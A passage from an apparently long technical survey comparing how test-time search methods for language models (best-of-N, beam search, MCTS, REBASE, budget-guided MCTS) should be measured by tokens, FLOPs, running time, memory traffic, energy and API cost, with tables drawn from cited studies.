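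1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / [p(1 − FNR)],

where TNR is the share of invalid proofs that the automated verifier rejects, and FNR is the share of valid proofs that it rejects by mistake.

OSVerify divides each proof into pieces and asks a model to propose possible errors in the whole proof and in each piece. A validator then judges each proposed error 16 times, and OSVerify rejects the proof if the validator rates any one error as serious in enough of those judgments. The baseline asks a model to judge the whole proof 16 times. On solutions to problems from the Putnam mathematics competition, with at most 5% of valid proofs wrongly rejected, the baseline rejected 38.4% of invalid proofs and OSVerify rejected 70.4%. Training the validator raised OSVerify's rate to 89.6%.

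If 5% of the proofs are valid, an expert who reads everything needs 20 reviews to find one valid proof. The baseline filter reduces this to 13.3, OSVerify to 6.9, and OSVerify with the trained validator to 3.1. These reductions may be overstated, because Nie and colleagues set the rejection threshold on the same proofs they used for testing.

OSVerify reduces the number of expert reviews by making more model calls. For a proof with five proposed errors, it makes 80 validator calls, plus the calls that divide the proof and propose the errors. The baseline makes 16 calls. Giving the baseline more calls would not have the same effect, because its rejection rate levels off as the number of judgments grows. Nie and colleagues also compared the methods at equal numbers of input and output tokens on a set of research-level problems. OSVerify rejected more invalid proofs at every token budget, and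 with the trained validator it reached a rejection rate of 58% with almost four times fewer tokens.

OSVerify, run with stronger models on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI, found mistakes in all of them. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions held after revision. An expert needs much longer to check a research paper like these than a competition solution, but each counts as one review. When proofs differ greatly in length or difficulty, hours of expert time would be a better unit than the number of reviews.

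## Tree search counted in nodes, finished answers and tokens

The budget for a classical search program is usually a number of nodes. In a chess program, a node is one board position. The program scores most positions with the same evaluation function, so each node takes about the same amount of work. When two search rules run inside the same program, equal node counts therefore mean roughly equal computation on any machine.

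Node counts are a poor basis for comparison when two programs evaluate positions differently. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports a 100-game chess match between AlphaZero, which evaluates positions with a deep neural network, and Stockfish, which used a much faster handcrafted formula. AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish 70 million. Each had one minute per move, so AlphaZero could search about 4.8 million positions and Stockfish about 4.2 billion. AlphaZero won 28 games and lost none. If both had been limited to the same number of positions, Stockfish would have had about 0.07 seconds for every minute AlphaZero used. Equal time was not a neutral choice either, because AlphaZero ran on four specialized processors and Stockfish on 64 ordinary processor threads.

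Sometimes no common unit exists. *TsuGO* (2026), a benchmark of Go problems, scores language models on token efficiency but leaves this score undefined for classical search programs, which count their compute in playouts or visits and generate no text.

### Why nodes are uneven in language-model search

In language-model search, the experimenter decides how much text a node holds. The original search with the ThinkPRM verifier starts a new step at every blank line and allows a depth of 20. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) uses the same verifier with 2,048 tokens per step and a depth of 4, so one of its nodes can hold more text than two complete solutions in the worked example above.

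Branches also share text. If two answers of 1,000 tokens split after token 600, the tree generates 1,400 tokens instead of 2,000. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) compared independent sampling with trees that fork at evenly spaced or random points. With the same number of generated tokens, the trees were more likely to contain a correct answer than the independent samples.

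Pruning has the opposite effect, because dropped branches still use tokens. New branches may also add little. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, found that continuations sampled from the same partial solution are mostly duplicates that lead to a few distinct answers. Their method expands fewer candidates where these continuations agree, and used up to 90% fewer tokens at comparable accuracy.

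Sharony, Greenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Make Every Expansion Count*, measured how much this unevenness matters in code repair. Each node is a complete program, for which a language model proposes three edits. Expanding an edit means writing the revised program and running its tests. The model had already expanded every edit down to a depth of four, so all the search methods explored the same trees and differed only in the order they chose. These are averages over 5,001 faulty programs, up to the first version that passed every test:

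| Search method | Expansions | Output tokens | Tokens per expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeTriage | 11.54 | 14,960 | 1,296 |
| AB-MCTS | 14.62 | 18,120 | 1,239 |
| REx | 14.92 | 17,030 | 1,141 |
| Random choice | 16.54 | 18,980 | 1,148 |
| Depth-first | 17.01 | 17,180 | 1,010 |
| Breadth-first | 17.14 | 22,420 | 1,308 |

The new method, CodeTriage, uses a small model to predict how many more edits each proposal would need. REx and AB-MCTS choose mainly by the share of tests that each program passes. AB-MCTS needs the fewest expansions of the older methods, but it uses more tokens than REx and depth-first search. Depth-first search needs 16% more expansions than AB-MCTS but 5% fewer tokens. The standard errors are about 600 tokens, so the order of AB-MCTS and depth-first search by tokens is not certain.

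One possible reason is that programs at the maximum depth need no further proposals. Depth-first search reaches that depth after four expansions and then spends much of its time there, whereas breadth-first search must first try all 39 edits at the shallower levels. CodeTriage comes first by either measure, but its lead over the best older method is 21% in expansions and only 12% in tokens.

The number of candidates is a much worse guide to token use in evolutionary search, which repeatedly asks a model to improve the best programs found so far. Researchers usually count the programs it proposes. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony et al., 2026) found that each proposal takes 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, because the prompt includes the current program and part of an archive of earlier ones. A program written independently from the task description alone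 takes 4,000 to 6,000. When the two methods are compared at equal numbers of programs, evolutionary search therefore uses roughly six times as many tokens as independent sampling.

Correcting this gave independent sampling six times as many attempts, but evolution's average lead over 15 combinations of task and method fell only from 9% at equal program counts to 7% at equal token counts. Only one lead reversed, from 2% ahead to 1% behind, and that difference is within the noise. Independent sampling had nearly stopped improving on most of the tasks, so the extra attempts added little.

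### Best-of-8 against tree search on 23 problem sets

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compares best-of-N with several tree searches on 23 sets of math problems, from grade-school arithmetic to AIME. The generator was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the verifier was a PRM of the same size from the same model family.

Best-of-8 returns the answer whose last step has the highest score. Beam search keeps 4 partial solutions and generates 6 next steps from each, ranking them by either their latest or cumulative score. Greedy search keeps only one partial solution. Best-first search always expands the highest-scoring partial solution in the tree. MCTS completes an answer from each new step and uses the PRM's score for the finished answer.

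The following table combines accuracy with figures from the study's appendix. Token counts are totals over all the problems. The published length of the final answers for best-of-8 appears to cover all eight answers, so the last column shows one eighth of it:

| Method | Accuracy | Generated tokens (millions) | Relative to best-of-8 | Finished answers reached | Tokens in final answers (millions) |
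|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% | 82 | 1.0 | 98.2% | 10 |
| Greedy, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% | 56 | 0.7 | 97.9% | 9 |
| Greedy, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% | 187 | 2.3 | 98.2% | 9 |
| Beam search, latest score | 71.8% | 202 | 2.5 | 98.7% | 9 |
| Beam search, cumulative score | 71.9% | 210 | 2.6 | 96.5% | 9 |
| MCTS | 71.2% | 894 | 10.9 | 97.8% | 7 |
| Best-first search | 46.0% | 652 | 8.0 | 52.7% | 5 |

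No tree search was significantly better than best-of-8. Better selection could have raised best-of-8's accuracy, since at least one of its eight answers was correct 79.8% of the time. Beam search used about 2.5 times as many tokens as best-of-8, and MCTS nearly 11 times as many. Greedy search with 6 candidates was the only tree search in the table that used fewer tokens than best-of-8.

The share of finished answers doesn't reflect these differences. Every tree search except best-first search is within two percentage points of best-of-8. The share also doesn't show how many finished answers each method could choose from. Best-of-8 had eight. Beam search generated enough text for about 20 answers but ended with at most four, and MCTS generated enough for about 87. Their final answers were slightly shorter than those of best-of-8, so the extra tokens went into discarded branches and trial completions.

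Snell and colleagues' rule for counting samples comes much closer to beam search's token use. Under this rule, beam search with 24 candidates per step counts as 24 samples, three times the budget of best-of-8. The measured token ratio is 2.5 or 2.6, and the shorter answers explain most of the difference.

The MCTS average also depends heavily on MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science and math questions on which MCTS scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Without that set, MCTS would average 73.0% and best-of-8 would average 72.6%. MCTS may therefore be about as accurate as best-of-8, but these results don't justify using 11 times the tokens. The token counts also leave out the PRM's compute, which would probably raise beam search's compute total further.

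Cinquin and colleagues attribute the poor results of tree search to unreliable scores for early steps. The correlation between the PRM's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but 0.37 ten steps earlier. Best-of-8 relies on the score at the end, while beam search has to use earlier scores to prune. MCTS avoids the early scores by completing its answers, which probably explains much of its token use.

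The drop from 0.5 to 0.37 is only partly a defect of the PRM. Even a perfect estimate of the chance of success would correlate less with the outcome early in a solution, when it could still turn out right or wrong. The average solution also has fewer than ten steps, so the figure for ten steps before the end comes from longer-than-average solutions, which may belong to harder problems.

Selecting among finished answers also worked better than PRM-guided generation for a diffusion language model, which fills in a text over repeated passes. *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* (2026) compares the two methods on GSM8K at matched budgets. Selection was more accurate by 10.0 points with a budget of 8 and by 12.7 points with a budget of 32.

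### REBASE and the cost of unfinished branches

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, used FLOPs to compare tree search with independent sampling. On MATH, MCTS was less accurate than sampling at every compute budget. With 32, 64 or 128 expansions, MCTS often left solutions unfinished, so there were fewer answers to vote on. They suggest that MCTS did worse because rollouts use a lot of compute. But in the version their appendix describes, the PRM scores new steps directly, without completing the answer, so the unfinished solutions may have been the larger problem.

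Their alternative, REward BAlanced SEarch (REBASE), uses the PRM's scores to decide how many continuations each partial solution gets:

1. Generate N first steps and set the remaining budget B to N.
2. Score every partial solution at the current depth with the PRM.
3. Subtract the number of newly finished solutions from B, and stop if B reaches zero.
4. Divide B among the unfinished partial solutions according to their scores.
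5. Generate that many next steps from each, and return to step 2.

A partial solution j with score R(j) gets

W(j) = round[B · exp(R(j)/T) / Σ exp(R(k)/T)]

continuations, where the sum runs over the partial solutions at that depth. The constant T sets how strongly the search favors high scores. Wu and colleagues use T = 0.1, so a lead of 0.1 in score brings about 2.7 times as many continuations. With B = 16 and three partial solutions scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the numbers of continuations are 11, 4 and 1. Beam search would give every survivor the same number.

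REBASE ends with about N finished answers and generates about N steps at each depth, so it needs roughly as much text as N independent answers. On MATH, with a weighted vote at the end, it needed fewer answers than sampling to reach higher accuracy:

| Generator | Sampling: answers, FLOPs, accuracy | REBASE: answers, FLOPs, accuracy | FLOPs saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 256, 8.70 × 10¹⁴, 42.8% | 32, 1.36 × 10¹⁴, 45.0% | 84% |
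| Llemma-7B | 256, 10.0 × 10¹⁴, 45.5% | 32, 1.48 × 10¹⁴, 46.8% | 85% |
| Llemma-34B | 64, 12.1 × 10¹⁴, 46.7% | 32, 7.08 × 10¹⁴, 49.2% | 41% |

Counting finished answers slightly overstates the compute REBASE saves, because its answers take more compute than independent ones. Generating 32 answers with REBASE took 18% more FLOPs than generating 32 independent ones with Llemma-7B, 25% more with Mistral-7B and 41% more with Llama-3-8B. Using an eighth as many answers therefore saves a little less than seven eighths of the compute.

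The FLOPs appear to cover only the generator, because Wu and colleagues list the same total for majority voting and best-of-N. Their PRM had 34 billion parameters, nearly five times as many as the smaller generators. If the PRM keeps its intermediate results, including its compute multiplies the totals for REBASE and weighted voting by about the same factor, so REBASE with Llemma-7B still uses about a seventh as much compute as weighted voting. If solutions have ten steps and the PRM rereads every prefix, REBASE's advantage shrinks from a factor of 6.8 to about 1.4.

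Counting the PRM's compute could also reverse a result about model size. Wu and colleagues report that Llemma-7B needs about half the FLOPs of Llemma-34B to reach comparable accuracy. Each of its tokens takes about a fifth as much compute, so it must generate about 2.4 times as many tokens. If the PRM reads every token once, it adds 34 billion parameters per generated token to both systems, raising the totals to 41 billion for Llemma-7B and 68 billion for Llemma-34B. Llemma-7B then uses about 46% more FLOPs than Llemma-34B.

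### Telling the search how many tokens remain

Most tree searches do not adjust to how many tokens they have left, so they can waste their last tokens on new branches they cannot finish. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki, 2026) proposes budget-guided MCTS (BG-MCTS), which changes its decisions as the budget runs down.

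The budget B is the number of tokens the generator may write for one question. The search tracks the fraction that remains,

ρ = 1 − (tokens used)/B,

which falls from 1 to 0. At a partial solution p, the score of an existing continuation s is

V(s) + ρ · c · P(s) · √(ln m(p) / m(s)).

V(s) is the average value of s and the nodes below it, P(s) is a preference based on the verifier's scores, and m is the number of nodes in a branch. The constant c has the same role as in ordinary MCTS. Multiplying the exploration term by ρ makes the search favor little-explored branches less as the budget runs out.

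An unfinished node also gets a bonus for its depth, which enters the average V(s):

κ · (1 − ρ) · (depth of the node)/(typical depth of a finished answer).

With the published setting κ = 1, a node at the typical depth gets a bonus of 0 at the start of the search, 0.5 halfway through and nearly 1 at the end. The verifier's scores range from 0 to 1, so the bonus can outweigh them late in the search. Finished answers get no bonus, which pushes the search toward completing promising solutions.

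At each node, the search can also add a new continuation instead of following an existing one. That option has the score

μ + λ · ρ · σ²,

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the scores of the existing continuations, and λ is 1 in the experiments. The search is therefore more likely to branch where the existing continuations differ in quality, but less so as tokens run out.

Each iteration of BG-MCTS then works as follows:

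1. Calculate ρ from the tokens used so far.
2. Start at the root and repeatedly choose the option with the highest score.
3. At a leaf, generate two continuations. If the option to branch wins earlier, generate one new continuation there.
4. Score the new text, update the branch averages and add the new tokens to the total.
5. Stop when the budget is spent and return the finished answer with the highest score, or otherwise begin the next iteration.

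Miyamoto and colleagues tested budgets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 tokens. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest level of MATH. Best-of-N generated as many answers as the budget allowed. The last two columns count finished answers over all problems at the largest budget:

| Method | 10,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens | 30,000 tokens | Finished answers | Correct finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
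| Best-of-N | 63.2% | 66.4% | 70.2% | 6,665 | 3,796 |
| MCTS | 61.9% | 65.7% | 65.9% | 9,520 | 6,707 |
| Beam search | 32.8% | 53.7% | 59.7% | — | — |
| BG-MCTS | 66.2% | 69.9% | 71.1% | 12,591 | 10,570 |

Ordinary MCTS does slightly worse than best-of-N at equal tokens, which fits Cinquin and colleagues' finding that it gained nothing even with many more tokens. Averaged over the three budgets, BG-MCTS beat ordinary MCTS by 4.0 to 4.6 points and best-of-N by 0.7 to 3.3 points, depending on which of three generators it used. This part of the test has 134 problems, so a lead of 0.7 points is about one problem.

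Beam search's settings hurt its results at small budgets. It kept 5 partial solutions and generated 10 continuations of each, for up to 50 candidates per step. A budget of 10,000 tokens allows only 200 tokens for each of 50 candidates, so the search often cannot finish a solution. A narrower beam might have done much better at these budgets.

Counting finished answers would be a misleading way to measure progress. At 30,000 tokens, BG-MCTS found 2.8 times as many correct answers as best-of-N, but its accuracy was only 0.9 points higher. Many answers in a tree share most of their reasoning, and the search can continue from a finished answer by prompting the model to reconsider it.

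The mismatch was larger for Llama-3.1-8B on 60 AIME problems. With 30,000 tokens per problem, BG-MCTS found 414 correct answers and best-of-N found 48, but BG-MCTS solved only about six problems (10.6%) and best-of-N about three (5.6%). Most of the extra correct answers were therefore repeated solutions to the same few problems.

The token budget also leaves out some computation. Miyamoto and colleagues count neither the input tokens nor the analyses written by the generative verifier, GenPRM-7B. An analysis may well be longer than the step it evaluates, so a nominal budget of 10,000 tokens could require much more computation. The verifier also analyzes the steps of complete answers in best-of-N, so the omission affects both methods, though not necessarily equally.

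An additional test on physics problems is weaker evidence for practical use. No suitable verifier was available, so Miyamoto and colleagues scored each unfinished solution by completing it five times and checking the results against the known answer, which a real search would not have.

In the code-repair trees, Sharony and colleagues found that BG-MCTS needed fewer expansions than random choice (15.67 against 16.54) but more output tokens (19,950 against 18,980). Their version of BG-MCTS had no bonus for approaching a finished answer, because every node in those trees is already a complete program.

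## Rankings by running time and memory traffic

A token budget counts all tokens equally, although a search can generate many of them in parallel and must generate others in sequence. Running time reflects this difference and can change which method comes first. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Chinese technology company Meituan, tested four search methods on math problems and plotted their accuracy twice.

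MCTS was the most accurate when plotted against the generation budget, followed by beam search, best-of-N and majority voting. With accuracy plotted against hours of running time, best-of-N led at first and MCTS overtook it later. Beam search needed more time than MCTS to reach similar accuracy. Majority voting came last in both plots, even though it doesn't run a PRM.

The order may have changed because MCTS writes more text per counted generation, or because it spends more time waiting between steps. Readers can't tell which, because the study doesn't explain how it counts a generation for MCTS. Suppose an iteration starts from three finished steps in the ten-step example above, tries four candidates for the next step, and completes an answer from each. It writes 4 × 700 = 2,800 tokens. If the whole iteration counts as one generation, MCTS gets nearly three times as much text as best-of-N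 for the same budget. If each completed answer counts as one, MCTS gets less text than best-of-N. Counting whole iterations as single generations might also explain why MCTS did so well here, when Cinquin and colleagues found no gain from it even with 11 times the tokens of best-of-8.

Chen and colleagues also leave out the hardware and the batch size (the number of texts the hardware processes together). Their time axis is in hours, presumably for the whole set of problems. They recommend MCTS when computing resources are ample and best-of-N when they are limited, but a reader can't tell at how many seconds per question to switch from one to the other.

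### Why extra samples can take almost no extra time

A processor has to do arithmetic and also move data to and from memory. *Selection-Based Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes each stage of a computation by its FLOPs, the bytes it moves, and the hardware's top speed for each. If the two kinds of work overlap, the slower one sets the pace:

time ≈ max(FLOPs / FLOPs per second, bytes moved / bytes per second).

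Suppose a hypothetical processor performs 300 trillion FLOPs and moves 2 trillion bytes per second. To generate one token with a model of 7 billion parameters, stored in two bytes each, the processor has to read 14 billion bytes, which takes 7 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes about 0.05 milliseconds. When the processor generates one answer at a time, its arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time.

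When the same processor generates 16 answers together, it reads the parameters once for all of them. The arithmetic rises to 0.75 milliseconds, still far less than the 7 milliseconds spent reading the parameters, so generating one token for each of the 16 answers takes as long as generating a single token. The arithmetic takes as long as the reading only when there are about 150 answers.

This calculation leaves out the key-value cache. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) counts the memory traffic for one token as the parameters plus the stored context, which grows with the length of the text. For b answers of equal length, the traffic per step is roughly

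parameter bytes + b × context length × cache bytes per token.

Answers to the same question can share the cache for the prompt, but each needs its own cache for the text after the prompt. Extra answers therefore add almost no running time only while the second term is small.

*Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares writing one long answer with voting over several shorter ones on 500 MATH problems, using s1.1-32B, a model trained to reason at length. To reach about 83% accuracy, the single long answer needed roughly 2,500 tokens and voting needed 21,600, but voting finished 1.6 times sooner. Going from 1 answer to 16 raised accuracy by nearly 10% with almost no extra delay. With 64 answers, the larger cache slowed generation slightly.

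These measurements apply to small batches. On a busy server, other users' requests would fill the idle arithmetic units, so 15 extra answers for one user would slow down or displace someone else's.

Running time can also fall while arithmetic rises. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. Wang and colleagues used this to speed up QwQ-32B by up to 1.64 times. Drafting adds FLOPs, including some for tokens that the large model rejects, but the large model reads its parameters less often.

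### Equal FLOPs in one round and in ten

In the earlier example, best-of-16 and beam search with cached prefixes needed almost equal FLOPs. Suppose both run on the hypothetical processor above, with no other users, and ignore the time spent reading caches.

If every step had exactly 100 tokens, both searches would spend 7 seconds generating text. Real steps vary in length, and in every round beam search can't rank its 16 candidates until the longest is finished. Suppose the longest step in each round has 150 tokens. Best-of-16 waits only for the longest complete answer. Long and short steps partly cancel out within an answer, so 1,150 tokens is a reasonable figure for its length. Suppose also that each call to the PRM has a fixed delay of 0.2 seconds on top of its arithmetic.

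| | Best-of-16 | Beam search, ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Total FLOPs | 4.48 × 10¹⁴ | 4.48 × 10¹⁴ |
| Tokens written one after another | 1,150 | 1,500 |
| Generation time | 8.05 s | 10.5 s |
| PRM arithmetic | 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Fixed pauses | 0.2 s | 2.0 s |
| Elapsed time | 9.0 s | 13.3 s |

Beam search takes 47% longer for the same number of FLOPs, and a comparison at equal time would be even less favorable to it. If the longest of 64 answers has 1,200 tokens, best-of-64 would finish in about 11.6 seconds. Beam search with 16 candidates would then have to beat best-of-64, which uses four times as many FLOPs.

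Better software can remove most of the pauses. *KV-PRM* (2026) presents a PRM that reuses the generator's cache instead of rereading the text. Scoring took 4.6 milliseconds, compared with 172.0 for a PRM that reads text. But even if scoring took no time, beam search in the example would need 10.5 seconds and best-of-16 about 8, because beam search has to wait for the longest step.

### Searches that run out of memory

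Two tree searches with similar FLOPs can have different running times because their caches differ in size. *ETS* (2025) found that REBASE, which divides its continuations according to PRM scores, used about as many FLOPs and model calls as beam search but took much longer to run because its cache was larger. Branches can share the cache for the text they have in common, so the more they differ, the more data the hardware has to read at every step. If the cache no longer fits in memory, the search has to process its branches in successive batches. Wu and colleagues found that REBASE used far fewer FLOPs than independent sampling, but the reduction in running time may therefore be smaller.

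Running out of memory can even reverse a ranking by tokens. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden States as Early Signals*, compared three methods that start 64 answers and stop the unpromising ones early. Slim-SC drops answers that resemble others, DeepConf drops those in which the generator has low confidence, and their own method, STEP, drops those that a small trained scorer rates worst. These are the averages per problem on AIME 2025 with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model:

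| Method | Accuracy | Generated tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting, 64 answers | 86.7% | 1,454,000 | 1,430 |
| Slim-SC | 86.7% | 958,000 | 767 |
| DeepConf | 90.0% | 842,000 | 933 |
| STEP | 88.3% | 1,132,000 | 675 |

Of the three pruning methods, DeepConf uses the fewest tokens but takes the longest, while STEP uses the most tokens and finishes first. Their accuracies differ by at most one problem in thirty.

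The caches of 64 long answers don't fit on the single graphics processor used here. When memory fills up, the serving software suspends some answers, discards or moves their caches, and rebuilds them later. Waiting took about 40% of the time needed to generate an answer. STEP drops its lowest-rated answer when memory fills, so no answer has to wait. DeepConf finishes 16 answers to set its confidence threshold before it starts the other 48, which probably adds to its time. On EquiBench, a test of code understanding, DeepConf generated 24% fewer tokens than majority voting with the same Qwen3 model but took 37% longer.

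### Memory traffic and small models

Several studies discussed above found that a small model with many samples can match a larger model with less inference compute. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, argue that such comparisons overrate small models because FLOPs leave out memory access. They convert memory traffic into equivalent FLOPs, or eFLOPs, using the number of FLOPs the hardware could perform in the time it takes to move one stored value. With I for that number, and a prompt short enough to ignore, their formula becomes

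eFLOPs ≈ 2NPL + (r + I) · N · D · L².

Here N is the number of answers, L is the length of each, P is the number of parameters, D is the number of cached values per token, and r depends on the design of the attention layers. The first term is the 2P rule. The second grows with the square of the length, because every new token requires reading the cache for all earlier tokens. The formula omits parameter reads, on the assumption that a busy server spreads them over a large batch.

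Small models save little in the second term because their caches aren't much smaller. Qwen3-32B has 53 times as many parameters as Qwen3-0.6B but needs only 2.3 times as much cache for 32,000 tokens (8 GB versus 3.5 GB). Measured in FLOPs, 8,000 tokens from a 14-billion-parameter model are equivalent to about 24,000 from a 4-billion-parameter model. When memory traffic dominates, they are equivalent to only 9,000.

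Sadhukhan and colleagues applied both measures to Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. On AIME 2024, counting FLOPs favored small models with many samples, while counting eFLOPs favored the 14-billion-parameter model with fewer samples. Below that size, extra compute was better used on a larger model than on more samples. Choosing by eFLOPs cut the resources needed for a given accuracy by up to a factor of three.

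The threshold varies by model family. It was 14 billion parameters in the first family but 7 billion in a second, because the second family's 7-billion-parameter model has an unusually small cache. The size of the correction also depends on length. Above 4,096 tokens, attention's share of the total in this model is at least ten times that of the parameter arithmetic. The ratio is proportional to length, so at 500 tokens it would be a little above one. The correction is therefore much smaller for MATH solutions of a few hundred tokens, such as those in the study by Wu and colleagues.

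The comparison also assumes a perfect verifier that uses no resources, since it counts a problem as solved if any of the N answers is correct. It calculates resource use from the formula rather than timing complete searches. On a personal computer with one user, reading the parameters may take most of the running time, and Sadhukhan and colleagues acknowledge that smaller models may then be the better choice.

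### Choosing a method by waiting time

Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* that "compute-optimal is not always system-optimal". They ran reasoning models on MATH problems with up to four graphics processors. Splitting a 14-billion-parameter model across four processors made it only 1.7 times faster on average, so each token took about 2.4 times as much processor time. A 1.5-billion-parameter model ran slower on several processors than on one, probably because the processors had to exchange results. For each model, the FLOPs needed for an answer are nearly the same however many processors are used. However, the experiment varied the length of single answers and didn't compare search methods, so it doesn't show that any ranking of searches changes.

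Huang, Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute*, do compare search methods, and they let the user decide how much waiting matters. For each question, their system picks the method and settings with the highest value of

expected accuracy − λ_T · (tokens) − λ_L · (seconds).

The user sets both λ penalties. With λ_L = 0.005, for example, a search that takes 20 seconds longer has to be 10 percentage points more likely to succeed. A small trained model predicts accuracy from the question and the settings, while the predicted tokens and seconds are each setting's averages on training questions.

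The experiments compared majority voting, best-of-N and beam search on math problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter generator and a 7-billion-parameter PRM. With low penalties, the system often chose beam search, which was the most accurate but used far more tokens and time than the others. As either penalty rose, it switched to the other two methods. With no token penalty, accuracy came close to 50% at about 40 seconds per question. Unlike the compute-optimal strategy of Snell and colleagues, the system works without a fixed budget, but it needs new timings for each machine. The published timings come from one GPU that handled one question at a time, which favors methods that generate answers in parallel.

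### The energy used by the same samples

Energy depends on how long the hardware runs and how much power it draws. Kashaniyan and Jannesari (2026), in *Sample Count Is Not Enough*, generated eight answers per question with two small models and changed only how many answers they requested at once. The total number of generated tokens varied by 1% or less. This table shows energy and waiting time relative to a single batch of eight. The waiting time is the 95th percentile, which only one question in twenty exceeds:

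| Schedule | Energy, Phi-3-mini | Energy, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Waiting time, Phi-3-mini | Waiting time, Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One batch of eight | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two batches of four | 1.63 | 1.66 | 1.81 | 1.97 |
| Four batches of two | 2.71 | 2.86 | 3.21 | 3.57 |
| Eight single answers | 4.64 | 4.86 | 5.77 | 6.12 |

With Phi-3-mini, generating answers one at a time lowered average power from 178 to 140 watts, but the processor ran for six times as long. The ratios would probably be smaller on a server that combines requests from many users.

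Kashaniyan and Jannesari found in *ATEST* (2026) that other jobs on the same processor also affect energy use. Generating four answers to a GSM8K question used 121.7 joules on an otherwise idle processor and 455.6 joules when another job kept it busy. On a multiple-choice science test, energy use rose 4.1-fold. They explain that competing jobs make each batch run longer and raise the power draw while it runs.

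Part of this increase comes from the measurement method, which counts all the energy the processor uses while a batch runs, including energy for the other job. Average power on GSM8K rose from 77 to 431 watts, so much of the extra energy probably went to the competing work. Counting only each job's own share would give a smaller increase.

ATEST uses these measurements to decide when to stop sampling. It starts with one answer, estimates how much the next few would stabilize the vote, and continues only if the expected gain per joule is high enough. It averaged 2.09 answers per GSM8K question on an idle processor and 1.00 on a busy one.

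Sampling in small steps reduces the number of answers but can increase the wait. On CommonsenseQA, the stepwise version of ATEST averaged 2.85 answers per question, 32% fewer than the 4.19 averaged by a version that chooses the number in advance and generates all the answers in one batch. But the stepwise version's 95th-percentile waiting time was twice as long (0.18 seconds against 0.09), and it used more energy per correct answer (16.2 joules against 13.3).

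### Results that depend on the machine

Running times don't transfer well from one laboratory to another, because they depend on the processor, the batch size, the serving software and whatever else the machine is doing. A published time for beam search may mostly reflect a slow PRM that someone replaces a month later, just as image decoding took up much of the time in the image searches described earlier. A FLOP count for the same search would still be correct.

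But a user's waiting time also depends on all of these things. Someone who needs an answer within ten seconds has to run the search on a particular machine with particular software, and can't tell from a FLOP count whether it will finish in time. This is a good reason to measure time under the conditions in which people will use the system, although a ranking from one machine may not hold on another.

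Some quantities related to time do carry over to other hardware. In the example above, best-of-16 needs 1,150 sequential token steps and one round of scoring, while beam search needs 1,500 steps and ten rounds. Readers can estimate running time on their own hardware by multiplying these counts by their time per step and per round. For memory, *ArborKV* (2026) reports the largest number of tokens a tree search holds in its cache at once, which depends less on the hardware than the number of bytes does.

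Published studies often omit the details needed for such estimates. Kashaniyan and Jannesari checked six well-known papers on generating multiple answers, including the one by Snell and colleagues. All six gave the number of answers and two named the hardware, but none stated how many answers the model generated per call or how much energy it used.

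## Every call charged in money

People who use a model through a provider's API (the interface through which programs send it requests) usually can't find out what hardware runs it or how many other requests share the processor. They do get a bill. Most providers set one price for the tokens a model reads and another for the tokens it writes, so a call costs

(input price) · (input tokens) + (output price) · (output tokens).

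Researchers can add up the cost of all the calls even when the generator and the verifier come from different companies that don't publish their models' sizes. Outsiders can't estimate FLOPs for those models.

Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, compared reasoning methods by money, total tokens and number of queries, and recommended tokens as the best general measure. At equal budgets, majority voting often matched or beat more elaborate methods, such as debates among several copies of a model. A method they built for the comparison, which asks for four answers in each query, beat majority voting at equal numbers of queries but never at equal numbers of tokens.

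But token counts don't reflect differences in price between models. Wang and colleagues also tested Tree of Thoughts, a search in which one model proposes steps and the same or another model evaluates them. They used 100 puzzles that each require combining four numbers to make 24, and GPT-4 always proposed the steps. With GPT-4 as the evaluator, the search solved 76 puzzles for $159.87 at August 2023 prices. With GPT-3.5 as the evaluator, it solved 72 for $33.53, so using GPT-4 cost about $32 more for each additional puzzle solved.

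GPT-4 cost 15 times as much as GPT-3.5 per input token and 30 times as much per output token. If both evaluators processed about the same amount of text, the two searches would have similar token and query counts, but evaluation would make up more than 80% of the more expensive search's bill.

### Units in earlier studies

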